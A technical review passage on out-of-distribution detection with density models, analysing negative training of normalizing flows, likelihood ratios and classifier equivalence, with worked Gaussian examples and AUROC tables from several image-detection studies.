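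At $\lambda = 0$ the target is $p$ itself. As $\lambda$ grows, $A$ shrinks, because it contains only inputs where $p/q > \lambda$. If the two distributions do not overlap, $\bar p$ equals $p$ at any weight, so negative training would ideally leave the in-distribution density unchanged.

### The plain objective has no maximum

Step 4 contains a gap. Because the plain difference has no maximum, it can't single out one density as the best.

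To see this, we can take almost any density on $A$, give it a share $1 - \delta$ of the total mass, and spread the remaining $\delta$ over $B$. As $\delta$ shrinks to 0, the objective goes to infinity whatever the shape on $A$. A model with the wrong shape on $A$ can therefore beat one with the right shape by having a slightly lower density on $B$. Step 3 establishes only the weaker result that, for a fixed density on $B$, the best shape on $A$ is that of $\bar p$.

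In an appendix to the version of their paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, Schmier and colleagues acknowledge that the loss diverges. In practice they clamp it by treating any outlier log-likelihood below a threshold $\log \varepsilon$ as equal to $\log \varepsilon$. They found this sufficient for detection, but they do not prove what the clamped objective learns, and the proof that follows is not in their paper.

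### A floor restores the result

The clamped objective is

$$\int \Big[\, p(x) \log p_\theta(x) - \lambda q(x) \max\{\log p_\theta(x), \log \varepsilon\} \Big] dx.$$

We want the density that maximises this. Pick a constant $\kappa > 0$ and, at each $x$ separately, find the value $u$ that maximises

$$p(x) \log u - \lambda q(x) \max\{\log u, \log \varepsilon\} - \kappa u.$$

If these values integrate to one over all $x$, they form the optimal density. No other density does better at any $x$, and the term $\kappa u$ integrates to $\kappa$ for every density, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

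The derivative with respect to $u$ is $(p - \lambda q)/u - \kappa$ above the floor and $p/u - \kappa$ below it. Working through the cases gives

$$p_\theta(x) = \max\left\{ \frac{p(x) - \lambda q(x)}{\kappa},\; \min\left\{\frac{p(x)}{\kappa},\, \varepsilon\right\} \right\}.$$

Wherever the learned density is above the floor $\varepsilon$, it is proportional to $p - \lambda q$, as Schmier and colleagues claim. Where $p - \lambda q$ is too small to keep the density above the floor but $p/\kappa$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, the density is exactly $\varepsilon$, because the in-distribution data would push it up if it were lower and the outliers would push it down if it were higher. Where $p/\kappa$ is below $\varepsilon$, the outlier term has no effect and the density is $p/\kappa$.

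The solution is at least $\max\{0, p - \lambda q\}/\kappa$ and at most $p/\kappa$. These bounds total $C/\kappa$ and $1/\kappa$, so $\kappa$ must lie between $C$ and 1. If $A$ is not empty, $\kappa$ approaches $C$ and the learned density approaches $\bar p$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. A floor above the highest value of $p$ gives $\kappa = 1$ and $p_\theta = p$, as if there were no outlier set.

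Schmier and colleagues saw this second case in a one-dimensional experiment. With the threshold above the in-distribution log-density, the outliers did not affect their flow, and it learned $p$. Very low thresholds made the fit worse near the peak, which they attribute to the flow also having to model the tails.

Similar reasoning applies to the sigmoid loss, which pushes an outlier's likelihood down less strongly as that likelihood falls. If $w(x)$ is the remaining weight on outliers at $x$, the optimum satisfies $\kappa\, p_\theta(x) = p(x) - w(x)\, q(x)$. Since $w(x)$ approaches zero as $p_\theta(x)$ does, the optimal density is positive wherever $p$ is positive. The model therefore estimates a softened version of the positive difference, without needing a floor.

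### A worked example with two Gaussians

Suppose the in-distribution data follow a standard Gaussian, and the outliers follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Schmier and colleagues checked their theory with a similar example, but they write the outlier distribution as $\mathcal{N}(1,2)$ without saying whether the 2 is the standard deviation or the variance.

At $\lambda = 1$, the learned density is positive where $p > q$. Taking logarithms gives

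$$-\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-1)^2}{8} + \ln 2 > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad 3x^2 + 2x < 1 + 8 \ln 2.$$

This holds for $x$ between about −1.85 and 1.18. About 15% of the in-distribution data fall outside that interval, 12% above it and 3% below. The ideal model gives these inputs zero density, so its score can't separate them from outliers. If the 2 is a variance rather than a standard deviation, the interval runs from −2.84 to 0.84 and excludes about 20% of the data.

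The learned density also differs in shape from $p$ inside the interval. The total difference $C$ is 0.39, so rescaling multiplies what is left after subtraction by about 2.6. The peak moves from 0 to −0.12 and rises from 0.40 to 0.58. $p$ has the same value at −1 and 1, but the learned density is 0.31 at −1 and 0.11 at 1, where outliers are more common.

With a floor of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\kappa$ comes to about 0.405, so the density in the middle is about 4% lower than without a floor. The weight $\lambda$ has a much larger effect:

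| Weight $\lambda$ | Where the learned density is positive | In-distribution data outside that region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.24 to 2.57 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | −2.37 to 1.70 | 5% |
| 1 | −1.85 to 1.18 | 15% |
| 2 | −1.00 to 0.33 | 53% |
| Above 2.36 | Nowhere | 100% |

These two distributions overlap heavily. Photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers overlap far less, so a weight of 1 should make the model reject much less in-distribution data. But the example shows that even a perfectly trained model can reject in-distribution data, and that a larger weight makes it reject more.

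### When the outlier set contains in-distribution data

A large collection of web images will usually include some that belong to the in-distribution source. Suppose a share $s$ of the outlier set consists of real outliers with density $q_0$, and the rest comes from $p$. Then $q = (1-s)p + s q_0$, and

$$p - \lambda q = \big[1 - \lambda(1-s)\big]\, p - \lambda s\, q_0.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is $s(p - q_0)$. Rescaling removes the factor $s$, so the target is the same as with a clean outlier set. Schmier and colleagues also prove this.

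That result depends on $\lambda$ being exactly one. For other values, contamination changes the weight on the real outliers to $\lambda s / [1 - \lambda(1-s)]$, provided the denominator is positive. If only 10% of the outlier set are real outliers, $\lambda = 0.9$ acts like a weight of 0.47, and $\lambda = 1.05$ acts like 1.9. At about 1.11, the in-distribution data cancel and no positive difference remains. Even when $\lambda$ is one, contamination makes training harder, because the difference between the two averages shrinks to a tenth of its size while the random variation between batches does not.

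### Likelihood ratios

The boundary of $A$ depends only on the ratio $p/q$, which researchers also use directly as a score for detecting outliers. This score divides an input's likelihood under the in-distribution model by its likelihood under a broader or background model, and a low ratio suggests an outlier. Both models can be trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, without a loss that pushes any likelihood down.

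The method comes from Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They assume that an input has a background part $x_B$, which follows general statistics, and a semantic part $x_S$, which is specific to the in-distribution data. If the two are independent, the likelihood is $p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. If both models also fit the background equally well, it cancels:

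$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S).$$

Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model. Ren and colleagues trained it on in-distribution data after replacing randomly chosen pixels or letters, usually 10% to 20% of them, with other values. This destroys much of the meaningful structure but keeps the general statistics. They tuned the replacement rate on a separate set of outliers but did not train on an outlier set.

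The background clearly matters in their experiments. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, an image's likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and MNIST digits have more black pixels than pictures of clothing. The AUROC for detecting MNIST images was 8.9% with the likelihood and 99.4% with the ratio.

Ren and colleagues also trained an autoregressive model on short DNA sequences from known classes of bacteria, and tested it on classes that biologists discovered after 2016. The likelihood largely followed the number of Gs and Cs in a sequence. Taking the ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%, a smaller gain on a test that is probably more realistic.

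### The ratio ranks inputs as a classifier does

An ideal likelihood ratio contains the same ranking as an ideal classifier, as Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove. Suppose we train a binary classifier to separate in-distribution inputs from outliers, with $k$ outliers for every in-distribution input. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier's probability that $x$ is in-distribution is

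$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x) + k\,q(x)} = \frac{r}{r + k}, \qquad r = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This rises whenever $r$ rises, so the classifier and the ratio put all inputs in the same order for any $k$. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order, so these are identical too. The proof requires $q$ to be positive over the whole input space. (The main text of the paper misprints the denominator, with the outlier density in both terms. The appendix has it right.)

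A plain density is the special case in which $q$ is uniform. The ideal score is then $p/(p+k)$ for a constant $k$, which ranks inputs exactly as $p$ does. A perfect density model is therefore equivalent, as a detector, to a classifier that separates the in-distribution data from uniform noise.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. It detected noise perfectly, but its AUROC averaged 45.9% over seven other test sets, compared with 57.1% for the likelihood of a PixelCNN++. The gap was much larger on some individual sets. On SVHN the classifier scored 71.2% and the PixelCNN++ 7.1%, while on photographs of classrooms they scored 34.7% and 89.0%. Uniform sampling practically never produces anything like a photograph, so neither form of training constrains how the model ranks real images. Trained models can therefore rank them very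 differently even though the two ideal scores are equivalent.

The energy-margin loss has the same ideal ranking. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution, Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the optimal energy is

$$E^*(x) = \pi(x)\, m_{\text{in}} + \big(1 - \pi(x)\big)\, m_{\text{out}},$$

which moves in a straight line from one margin to the other as $\pi(x)$ falls from one to zero.

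### The ranking is optimal for one kind of outlier

If test outliers have density $t$, the best possible detector thresholds $p/t$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other detector catches more outliers at the same false-alarm rate. A detector trained on $q$ ranks inputs by $p/q$ instead, so it is optimal when $t = q$. It is also optimal in a few other cases where $p/t$ and $p/q$ rank inputs in the same order, for instance if the test outliers are a mixture of $q$ and $p$. It may not be optimal for an unrelated $t$.

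In the Gaussian example, suppose the test outliers cluster tightly around −1. The ratio $p/q$ is 2 there, which is higher than for 53% of the in-distribution data, so the AUROC is about 47%, slightly worse than guessing. A detector built for that cluster could flag a narrow band around −1 and catch almost all of the outliers with few false alarms.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar gap with real images. They trained a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, and set its threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10. The classifier accepted almost none of the OpenImages photographs held out from training, but it accepted 84% of the images in CIFAR-100, which are outliers of another kind.

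### Difference and ratio where both densities are tiny

A positive difference density is zero exactly where the ratio is at most $\lambda$. Where the ratio is above $\lambda$, the two scores can rank points differently, because the difference equals $p\,(1 - \lambda q/p)$, which depends on $p$ as well as on the ratio. In the Gaussian example at $\lambda = 1$, the ratio is higher at −1.5 than at 1 (1.42 against 1.21), but the difference density is slightly lower at −1.5 (0.10 against 0.11). If the test outliers follow $q$, ranking by the ratio is optimal, and ranking by the difference is somewhat less accurate.

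Far from both distributions, the difference between the two densities works better than their ratio. For example, suppose both distributions are two-dimensional Gaussians with unit variance, the in-distribution one centred at (1, 1) and the outlier one at the origin. The log-ratio is then $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. At (1, 1), where the in-distribution density is highest, the log-ratio is 1, and an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the point a 73% probability of being in-distribution. At (10, 10), nearly 13 standard deviations from the in-distribution centre, the log-ratio is 19, and the same classifier gives a probability close to 100%. The difference there is about $10^{-36}$, so a detector that uses it would flag the point as out-of-distribution.

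Schmier and colleagues trained flows on an example with the same two centres and found that the ratio gave its highest in-distribution scores far away in the lower left. They attribute this to the exact log-ratio going to infinity in that direction. With equal variances it goes to minus infinity there, so their explanation works only if the in-distribution Gaussian is the wider of the two in that direction. Otherwise the high scores must come from errors in the flows. Such errors are a second weakness of the ratio. For a 32 by 32 colour image, an error of only 0.05 bits per dimension in one model shifts the log-ratio by about 106 nats.

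A broad outlier distribution helps with the first weakness. In the one-dimensional example, $q$ has wider tails than $p$, so the exact ratio falls to zero far from the data in both directions. A varied set of outlier images should have a similar effect, to the extent that it covers the space around the in-distribution data.

Schmier and colleagues conclude that their method reliably detects inputs far from both distributions. This is true of the ideal density, but a trained flow may not match it. The proof that maximum likelihood does not determine the density away from the training points still works with an outlier set, as long as the density is also left unchanged inside small balls around the training outliers. A flow can therefore fit both training sets and still assign high density to an unfamiliar image.

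The two scores also treat low-level features differently. Suppose that, given its content $s$, an image's low-level features $f$ have the same distribution in both datasets. Then

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}, \qquad p(x) - q(x) = p(f \mid s)\,\big(p(s) - q(s)\big).$$

The low-level factor cancels in the ratio but remains in the difference. Schmier and colleagues consider this useful because an image with familiar content and abnormal texture should also count as an outlier. But smooth images get a high likelihood largely from their low-level features, so with that factor kept, smooth outliers can still score too high. To prevent this, the second factor must be close to zero for those outliers, which the flow has to learn from the outlier set.

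### What a generative model adds to a classifier

If a perfect ratio and a perfect classifier give the same ranking, any advantage of training two density models must come from how they generalise from limited data. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the classifier as the simpler option.

Ren and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same kind of altered data. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, a classifier trained to separate normal from altered images had an AUROC of 45.5%, compared with 99.4% for the likelihood ratio. On the DNA sequences, the figures were 63.5% and 75.5%. The researchers suggest that the classifier learned features that reveal the alterations but don't help detect other outliers, whereas a model of $p(x)$ has to capture more of how the data arise. This is plausible, since a classifier can do well in training by using any cue that separates its two training sets.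 But the classifier was a small convolutional network and the image density model was a PixelCNN++, so the architecture may account for part of the gap.

The advantage was much less consistent when Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10. The PixelCNN++ ratio had an average AUROC of about 60% over seven test sets of images and smooth noise, compared with 53% for a classifier trained on the same altered images. On SVHN the classifier did better, with 55.1% compared with 12.6% for the ratio. Ren and colleagues had reported 93.1% for the ratio on the same pair of datasets, but Bitterwolf and colleagues could not reproduce this even with the original code and settings.

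## What happened when normalizing flows were trained against outliers?

A flow trained on photographs might assign too high a likelihood to images of house numbers because its network cannot distinguish the two. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training RealNVP on pairs of datasets with their thresholded loss, which raised the likelihood of one dataset and lowered that of the other.

### One dataset against another

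Kirichenko and colleagues trained six flows on three pairs of datasets: CIFAR-10 with CelebA, CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and FashionMNIST with MNIST. Each dataset in a pair served as the outliers for one flow. They used the same architecture and training settings as for their ordinary flows. All six flows gave the outlier dataset very low likelihood and separated it clearly from the in-distribution data. The ordinary RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 6% against SVHN. Since the same architecture separated these datasets when trained against outliers, that failure did not come from a lack of capacity.

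This result applies only to the kind of outlier each flow was trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues also plotted likelihoods for a third dataset that was not used in training. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 against CelebA gave SVHN a likelihood similar to CIFAR-10's, and the one trained against SVHN did the same for CelebA. The greyscale flows behaved similarly, with notMNIST (letters in various typefaces) as the third dataset. Training a flow to lower the likelihood of one outlier dataset therefore did not lower the likelihood of others enough to distinguish them from in-distribution data.

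Both findings are based on histograms, with no AUROC scores, which makes "similar" hard to interpret. The ordinary flow already scored 56% against CelebA, close to guessing, so training against SVHN seems to have achieved little. The ordinary flow scored 6% against SVHN. If the likelihoods of SVHN and CIFAR-10 now largely overlap, that score must have risen much closer to 50%. Training against CelebA may therefore have lowered the likelihood of SVHN images somewhat, though not enough for a usable detector.

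Kirichenko and colleagues contrast their result with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained a PixelCNN++ against a broad collection of web images. That model assigned a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to any other benchmark dataset. The two experiments used different models and different outlier sets, so either difference could explain why Hendrycks and colleagues' training transferred better. An experiment with a flow and a broad outlier set helps to separate these explanations.

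### A likelihood ratio with a general model

Schirrmeister and colleagues ran that experiment with Glow, using a random sample of one million images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They first used these images only to train a general model, and scored each image by the likelihood ratio between the in-distribution model and the general one. Neither model was trained to lower any image's likelihood at this stage, so the results show how much a broad collection of images helps without negative training.

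They did the same with PixelCNN++, using a general PixelCNN++ as the reference. The table gives AUROC percentages, averaged over three training runs. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Training data | Test outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, ratio | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.8 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 66.8 | 51.7 | 63.5 |
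| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 69.3 | 89.2 | 74.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 10.3 | 87.4 | 13.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 49.1 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 66.3 | 81.0 | 71.7 | 87.6 |

The ratio corrects the ranking of SVHN almost completely, but it helps much less when the two datasets look alike. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar photographs of different objects, so there is little low-level difference to cancel, and the models have to distinguish the objects. When the models are trained on CIFAR-100, the ratio detects CIFAR-10 barely better than chance. The two architectures give similar results, so neither the problem nor the improvement is specific to flows.

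The ratio works best when the two models make similar errors. With a CIFAR-10 Glow as the in-distribution model and a PixelCNN++ as the general one, the AUROC against SVHN was only 16.6%. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that the general PixelCNN++ fits the CIFAR datasets far better than Glow does, but has a smaller advantage on SVHN. Dividing by its likelihood therefore lowers the scores of CIFAR-10 images more than those of SVHN images. The opposite pairing, an in-distribution PixelCNN++ with a general Glow, scored 94.8%, but the same mismatch probably raised that figure, because in this pairing it favours CIFAR-10 images.

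Starting both models from the same parameters also seems to help. On CIFAR-100, an in-distribution Glow fine-tuned from the general model scored about 6 points higher at detection than one trained twice as long on CIFAR-100 alone. Using the image's PNG file size as a cruder reference gave an average of 73.0% over nine dataset pairs, compared with 85.7% using the general Glow and 61.3% using the likelihood alone.

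The approach worked partly on medical images. The in-distribution data were brain scans of one magnetic resonance type, and the outliers were scans of three other types. Glow's likelihood scored 53.3%, and its ratio to the Tiny Images model's likelihood scored 68.3%, although web photographs look nothing like brain scans. The ratio scored 78.3% with a general model trained on all four scan types, but training that model requires some knowledge of the test outliers in advance.

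### What the outlier loss added

Schirrmeister and colleagues next trained the in-distribution model with Tiny Images as an outlier set. They compared the margin loss of Hendrycks and colleagues with their own sigmoid loss, which measures each outlier against its likelihood under the general model.

They also scored images using only the final scale of the network. Their Glow processes an image at three scales and sets aside part of the output after each of the first two. The final scale works on a 4 by 4 grid, where each position describes a large part of the image, so that scale's contribution to the log-likelihood depends less on fine texture. The table gives AUROC percentages for Glows trained on CIFAR-10.

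| Test outliers | Added loss | Likelihood | Final scale only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | None | 8.8 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| SVHN | Margin | 84.2 | 84.2 | 96.5 |
| SVHN | Sigmoid | 95.5 | 96.4 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 51.7 | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Margin | 72.3 | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sigmoid | 84.9 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| LSUN | None | 69.3 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| LSUN | Margin | 82.0 | 82.0 | 75.7 |
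| LSUN | Sigmoid | 94.9 | 95.1 | 94.1 |

Negative training made the likelihood itself a good detector of datasets absent from training, which Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment had not done. Against SVHN, the AUROC of the plain likelihood rose from 8.8% to 95.5%. Training a flow against a broad outlier set can therefore help it detect datasets it was not trained on. The two experiments also used different architectures and losses, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the outlier set.

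Once the model had trained with the sigmoid loss, the ratio improved little on the likelihood. It was 3 points better against SVHN and slightly worse against the other two datasets. A developer could therefore use the general model only during training, which would halve the number of models the finished detector has to run.

The largest gain over the ratio alone was against CIFAR-100, from 66.8% to 84.5%. But CIFAR-100, like CIFAR-10, is a labelled selection from Tiny Images, which is also the source of the outlier set. A random sample of one million of the 80 million Tiny Images would include few CIFAR-100 test images, but those test images resemble the training outliers in style, size and subject. SVHN, LSUN and CelebA are better evidence of transfer. On CelebA, the ratio with the outlier loss scored 96.1%.

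SVHN alone is a weak test of whether outliers are needed, because the final scale of an ordinary Glow scored 92.9% against it without any outlier images. On CIFAR-100 the final scale scored only 60.0%, and the outlier set made a clear difference.

The margin loss improved detection with the plain likelihood on all three datasets but did worse than the sigmoid loss everywhere. It also reduced the ratio's AUROC against LSUN from 89.2% to 75.7%. The margin loss's detection performance dropped sharply late in training, so a shorter run might have scored better. The sigmoid loss also had an advantage because its settings were chosen on CIFAR-10, the in-distribution dataset in this comparison.

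With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the benefit largely disappeared. Averaged over SVHN, CIFAR-10 and LSUN, the ratio's AUROC was 73.7% without the outlier loss and 74.8% with it. Against SVHN, AUROC fell from 87.4% to 82.2%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs. Those settings may not suit CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is also the most varied of the three in-distribution datasets and the closest to Tiny Images, so negative training may remove more of its density.

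Training the general model against in-distribution images as well raised the averages to 93.8% for CIFAR-10 and 77.8% for CIFAR-100. Adding class labels and using images from other classes as further outliers raised them to 94.6% and 80.3%.

These averages are barely higher than those of a much simpler detector. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained an image classifier to separate the in-distribution data from Tiny Images, without class labels, and it averaged about 92% for CIFAR-10 and 77% for CIFAR-100. The classifier was better at telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart (89% and 70%, against 87% and 63% for the best unlabelled flow ratio). The flows were better at detecting SVHN (99% against 93% for CIFAR-10, and 85% against 73% for CIFAR-100). SVHN's house numbers look less like typical Tiny Images than CIFAR photographs do, so the flows may have an advantage on outliers unlike those used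 in training. But the gap could also come from the classifier's different architecture.

The outlier loss also changed which images scored highest. Among 120,000 Tiny Images, those with the highest likelihood under the ordinary CIFAR-10 Glow were of a single uniform colour. Those with the highest ratio contained a lot of blue, though some did show birds or planes. After training with the outlier loss, the top images by either score mostly resembled CIFAR-10. The outlier set also came from Tiny Images, so this comparison illustrates the effect of training but doesn't test the model on unfamiliar data.

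### Flows trained on features

Much of the work in these experiments went into overcoming the effect of low-level features. Schmier and colleagues reduced that effect before training the flow, by replacing each image with the output of a pretrained network called MoCo. MoCo learns from ImageNet photographs, without labels, to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar outputs for different photographs. The alterations include cropping, flipping and changing the colours, so the outputs have to capture what survives these changes.

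The flow then modelled these 128-dimensional features instead of thousands of pixel values, which also made it faster. Processing one ImageNet photograph took 11 milliseconds, including feature extraction, compared with 162 for a Glow model on pixels.

Schmier and colleagues trained the flow with the difference loss, clamped to keep it from diverging, and used ImageNet as the outlier set. They call the result a contrastive normalizing flow. In their main benchmark, they used one CIFAR-10 class as the in-distribution data and the other nine as test outliers, and repeated this for all ten classes. They compared the flow with several other methods that were given the same features.

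| Method on the same features | Uses an outlier set | Mean AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average training feature | No | 94.8 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | No | 95.6 |
| Plain flow | No | 95.2 |
| Ratio of two flows | Yes | 95.4 |
| Flow fine-tuned with the margin loss | Yes | 96.0 |
| Contrastive flow | Yes | 96.5 |

Most of this performance comes from the pretrained network's features. Measuring only how far an image's features lie from the training average gives 94.8%, higher than the 94.3% of CSI, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. Negative training adds a smaller but worthwhile 1.3 points over the plain flow, removing about a quarter of the remaining error. Contrastive flows that Schmier and colleagues trained directly on images were worse at detecting outliers of unknown kinds.

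The ratio barely improved detection here, although on pixels it had raised Glow's AUROC against SVHN by 85 points. This is probably because it helped on pixels mainly by cancelling the low-level features, and MoCo had already removed much of their influence.

The plain flow in this table also used outside data, since its features were trained on ImageNet. Negative training then used ImageNet again, as the outlier set. According to Schmier and colleagues, ImageNet covers all the classes in CIFAR-10. When a flow learned "deer" against ImageNet, its outliers therefore included pictures of cars, ships and cats, which were also categories in the test. The ImageNet pictures came from a different collection and carried no labels, but the benchmark tests transfer between collections more than transfer to unfamiliar kinds of object.

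Some pairs of classes were also harder to tell apart than the averages suggest. The contrastive flow trained on deer scored 70.5% against horses, and the one trained on cats scored 72.3% against dogs. Both scored 99.7% against trucks.

Negative training made a much larger difference when the whole of CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data and the outliers came from other datasets. The AUROC percentages were:

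| Method on the same features | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average training feature | 70.0 | 20.0 | 92.2 |
| Plain flow | 82.9 | 65.4 | 100 |
| Ratio of two flows | 84.7 | 68.3 | 100 |
| Flow fine-tuned with the margin loss | 81.3 | 65.0 | 99.9 |
| Flow fine-tuned with the difference loss | 84.7 | 84.7 | 99.7 |
| Contrastive flow | 84.4 | 90.3 | 99.8 |

(The paper prints means of 83.3% for the ratio and 82.8% for the margin loss. The columns average 84.3% and 82.1%.)

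Nearly all of the improvement was on SVHN. Its images of house numbers lie closer to the average CIFAR-10 feature than CIFAR-10 images do, as the 20.0% in the first row shows, so good features alone do not rank the two datasets correctly. The plain flow ranked them partly correctly, and the difference loss raised its AUROC by 25 points.

The margin loss had no effect on SVHN, even with the same features, architecture and outlier set. Fine-tuning with the difference loss for two epochs reached 84.7%, so fine-tuning itself was not the problem. The margin loss may have failed because most ImageNet features already had likelihoods below those of the in-distribution features by the required margin. Past that margin, only the difference loss keeps lowering them. The study did not test this explanation.

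On CIFAR-100, the plain flow on features scored 82.9% without negative training, close to the 84.9% that Schirrmeister and colleagues obtained from the likelihood of a pixel Glow trained against Tiny Images. Pretrained features can thus provide much of the same benefit as an outlier set, at least for photographs of objects. On SVHN, the pixel Glow scored 95.5% and the contrastive flow 90.3%, though the two studies used different outlier sets.

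Both approaches work less well on differences that their outside data do not cover. In another experiment, Schmier and colleagues split CelebA by gender label and treated one half as in-distribution and the other as outliers. They describe ImageNet as containing no close-up portraits. The contrastive flow averaged 85.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 84.3% for the margin loss and 81.3% for the plain flow. The fine-tuned version of the contrastive flow gained less than a point.

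### Narrow and contaminated outlier sets

Schmier and colleagues varied the breadth of the outlier set while holding everything else fixed, which neither Kirichenko and colleagues nor Schirrmeister and colleagues did. They used deer as the in-distribution class and mixtures of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 horses as the training outliers, ranging from all ImageNet to all horses. They tested on the eight remaining CIFAR-10 classes.

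With ImageNet alone as the outlier set, the contrastive flow scored 96.7% and the ratio 96.5%. With horses alone, they scored 93% and 75.6%. A plain flow trained without outliers beat both horse-trained detectors. Training against a single narrow class therefore made the detector worse at finding everything else, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues found only that it failed to help.

The theory of the positive difference density suggests that this happens because deer and horses overlap in the feature space. Subtracting the density of horses also removes density from many deer, which then look more like outliers. The ratio is affected more because trucks and ships lie far from both training sets, and ratios are unreliable there. In the histograms, some images from the other eight classes scored as more typical than any deer.

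Adding even a small share of horses to the mixture made the contrastive flow better at detecting horses, and it lost almost no accuracy on the other classes as long as the mixture contained a reasonable share of ImageNet. A developer who knows some likely outliers can therefore add them to a broad set without losing much accuracy on other outliers. Performance on horses levelled off at about 95% even when the mixture contained only horses, which Schmier and colleagues attribute to the overlap between the two classes.

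They also tested contamination by mixing in-distribution images into the outlier set. For flows trained on horses, the contrastive flow's AUROC stayed almost constant even when 90% of the outlier set consisted of horses, as their derivation predicts for equally weighted terms. The ratio's AUROC fell steadily because its general model became more like its in-distribution model. Both fell to about 50% when the outlier set contained only horses.

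### Known hazards in front of a robot

Developers of a specific system often have a few examples of things that have actually gone wrong, rather than a million web images. Mantegazza and colleagues studied this situation with their patrol robot. Normal footage showed the tidy, empty corridors of office and university buildings. The researchers staged most of the anomalies, which were of 16 types, including people, puddles, sawdust, open doors, small screws on the floor and a defocused camera.

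The training set had 56,066 normal frames and 18,201 anomalous ones. The test set, taken from separate recordings, had 46,585 normal frames and 9,515 anomalous ones. The autoencoder that compressed the images for the RealNVP was trained only on normal frames, so its features, unlike MoCo's, didn't draw on outside data. The study is therefore a useful check on whether negative training helps without a large pretrained network.

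The margin loss helped moderately, raising the AUROC from 73% to 80%, averaged over ten runs. A binary classifier trained on the same features and the same anomalies scored 73%, no better than the flow trained without anomalies. A second classifier, trained to recognise which of three environments a frame came from and to be uncertain about anomalies, scored 55%. Mantegazza and colleagues suggest that many anomalies do not make the environment harder to recognise. A puddle, for example, leaves most of the corridor visible.

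The reported gain over the plain flow may be slightly overstated. Mantegazza and colleagues chose the margin and the weight of the loss by comparing ten runs for each value, but their validation set contained no anomalies. If they compared the runs by AUROC, the anomalous frames must have come from the training or the test set, and they don't say which.

They also varied the number of anomalous training frames from 2 to 16,384. The flow reached 75% with 64 frames and improved little beyond 1,024. It outperformed the binary classifier at every size. With fewer than 64 frames, the classifier did worse than a flow trained on no anomalous frames. This fits how the two methods learn, since the classifier has to learn what is normal by contrast with a handful of anomalies, while the flow can still learn from the likelihood of more than 50,000 normal frames.

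The 80% figure comes mainly from new recordings of anomaly types that the flow had trained on. To test unseen types, Mantegazza and colleagues trained on 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 randomly chosen types, with 30 runs for each number, and measured detection of the remaining types separately. They plotted the results without giving exact figures. Training on more types did not make the flow worse at detecting unseen ones, and training on 12 made it slightly better, though that left only four of the 16 types unseen. Detection clearly improved only for the types in the training set.

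## What happened with autoregressive models, variational autoencoders and language models?

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues ran the first density experiments of this kind, training an autoregressive image model and two language models against broad outlier sets. Later researchers tried similar training on variational autoencoders, but much less work exists on energy-based and diffusion models.

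### PixelCNN++ against web images

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it for two epochs with their margin loss. Their outlier set was 80 Million Tiny Images, without the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Two epochs cover 100,000 CIFAR-10 images, so at one outlier per image, the fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the outlier set.

The test outliers were five datasets of real images and three kinds of synthetic image. The false-alarm columns give the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the outliers.

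| Test outliers | AUROC before, % | AUROC after, % | False alarms before, % | False alarms after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 15.8 | 75.8 | 98.8 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4 | 68.5 | 96.1 | 89.8 |
| Textures | 69.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 | 48.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 74.8 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 50.3 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 76.4 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 43.2 |
| Blobs with sharp edges | 93.2 | 99.5 | 17.2 | 1.3 |
| Rademacher noise | 44.2 | 56.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 |
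| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 65.8 | 83.7 | 66.6 | 46.4 |

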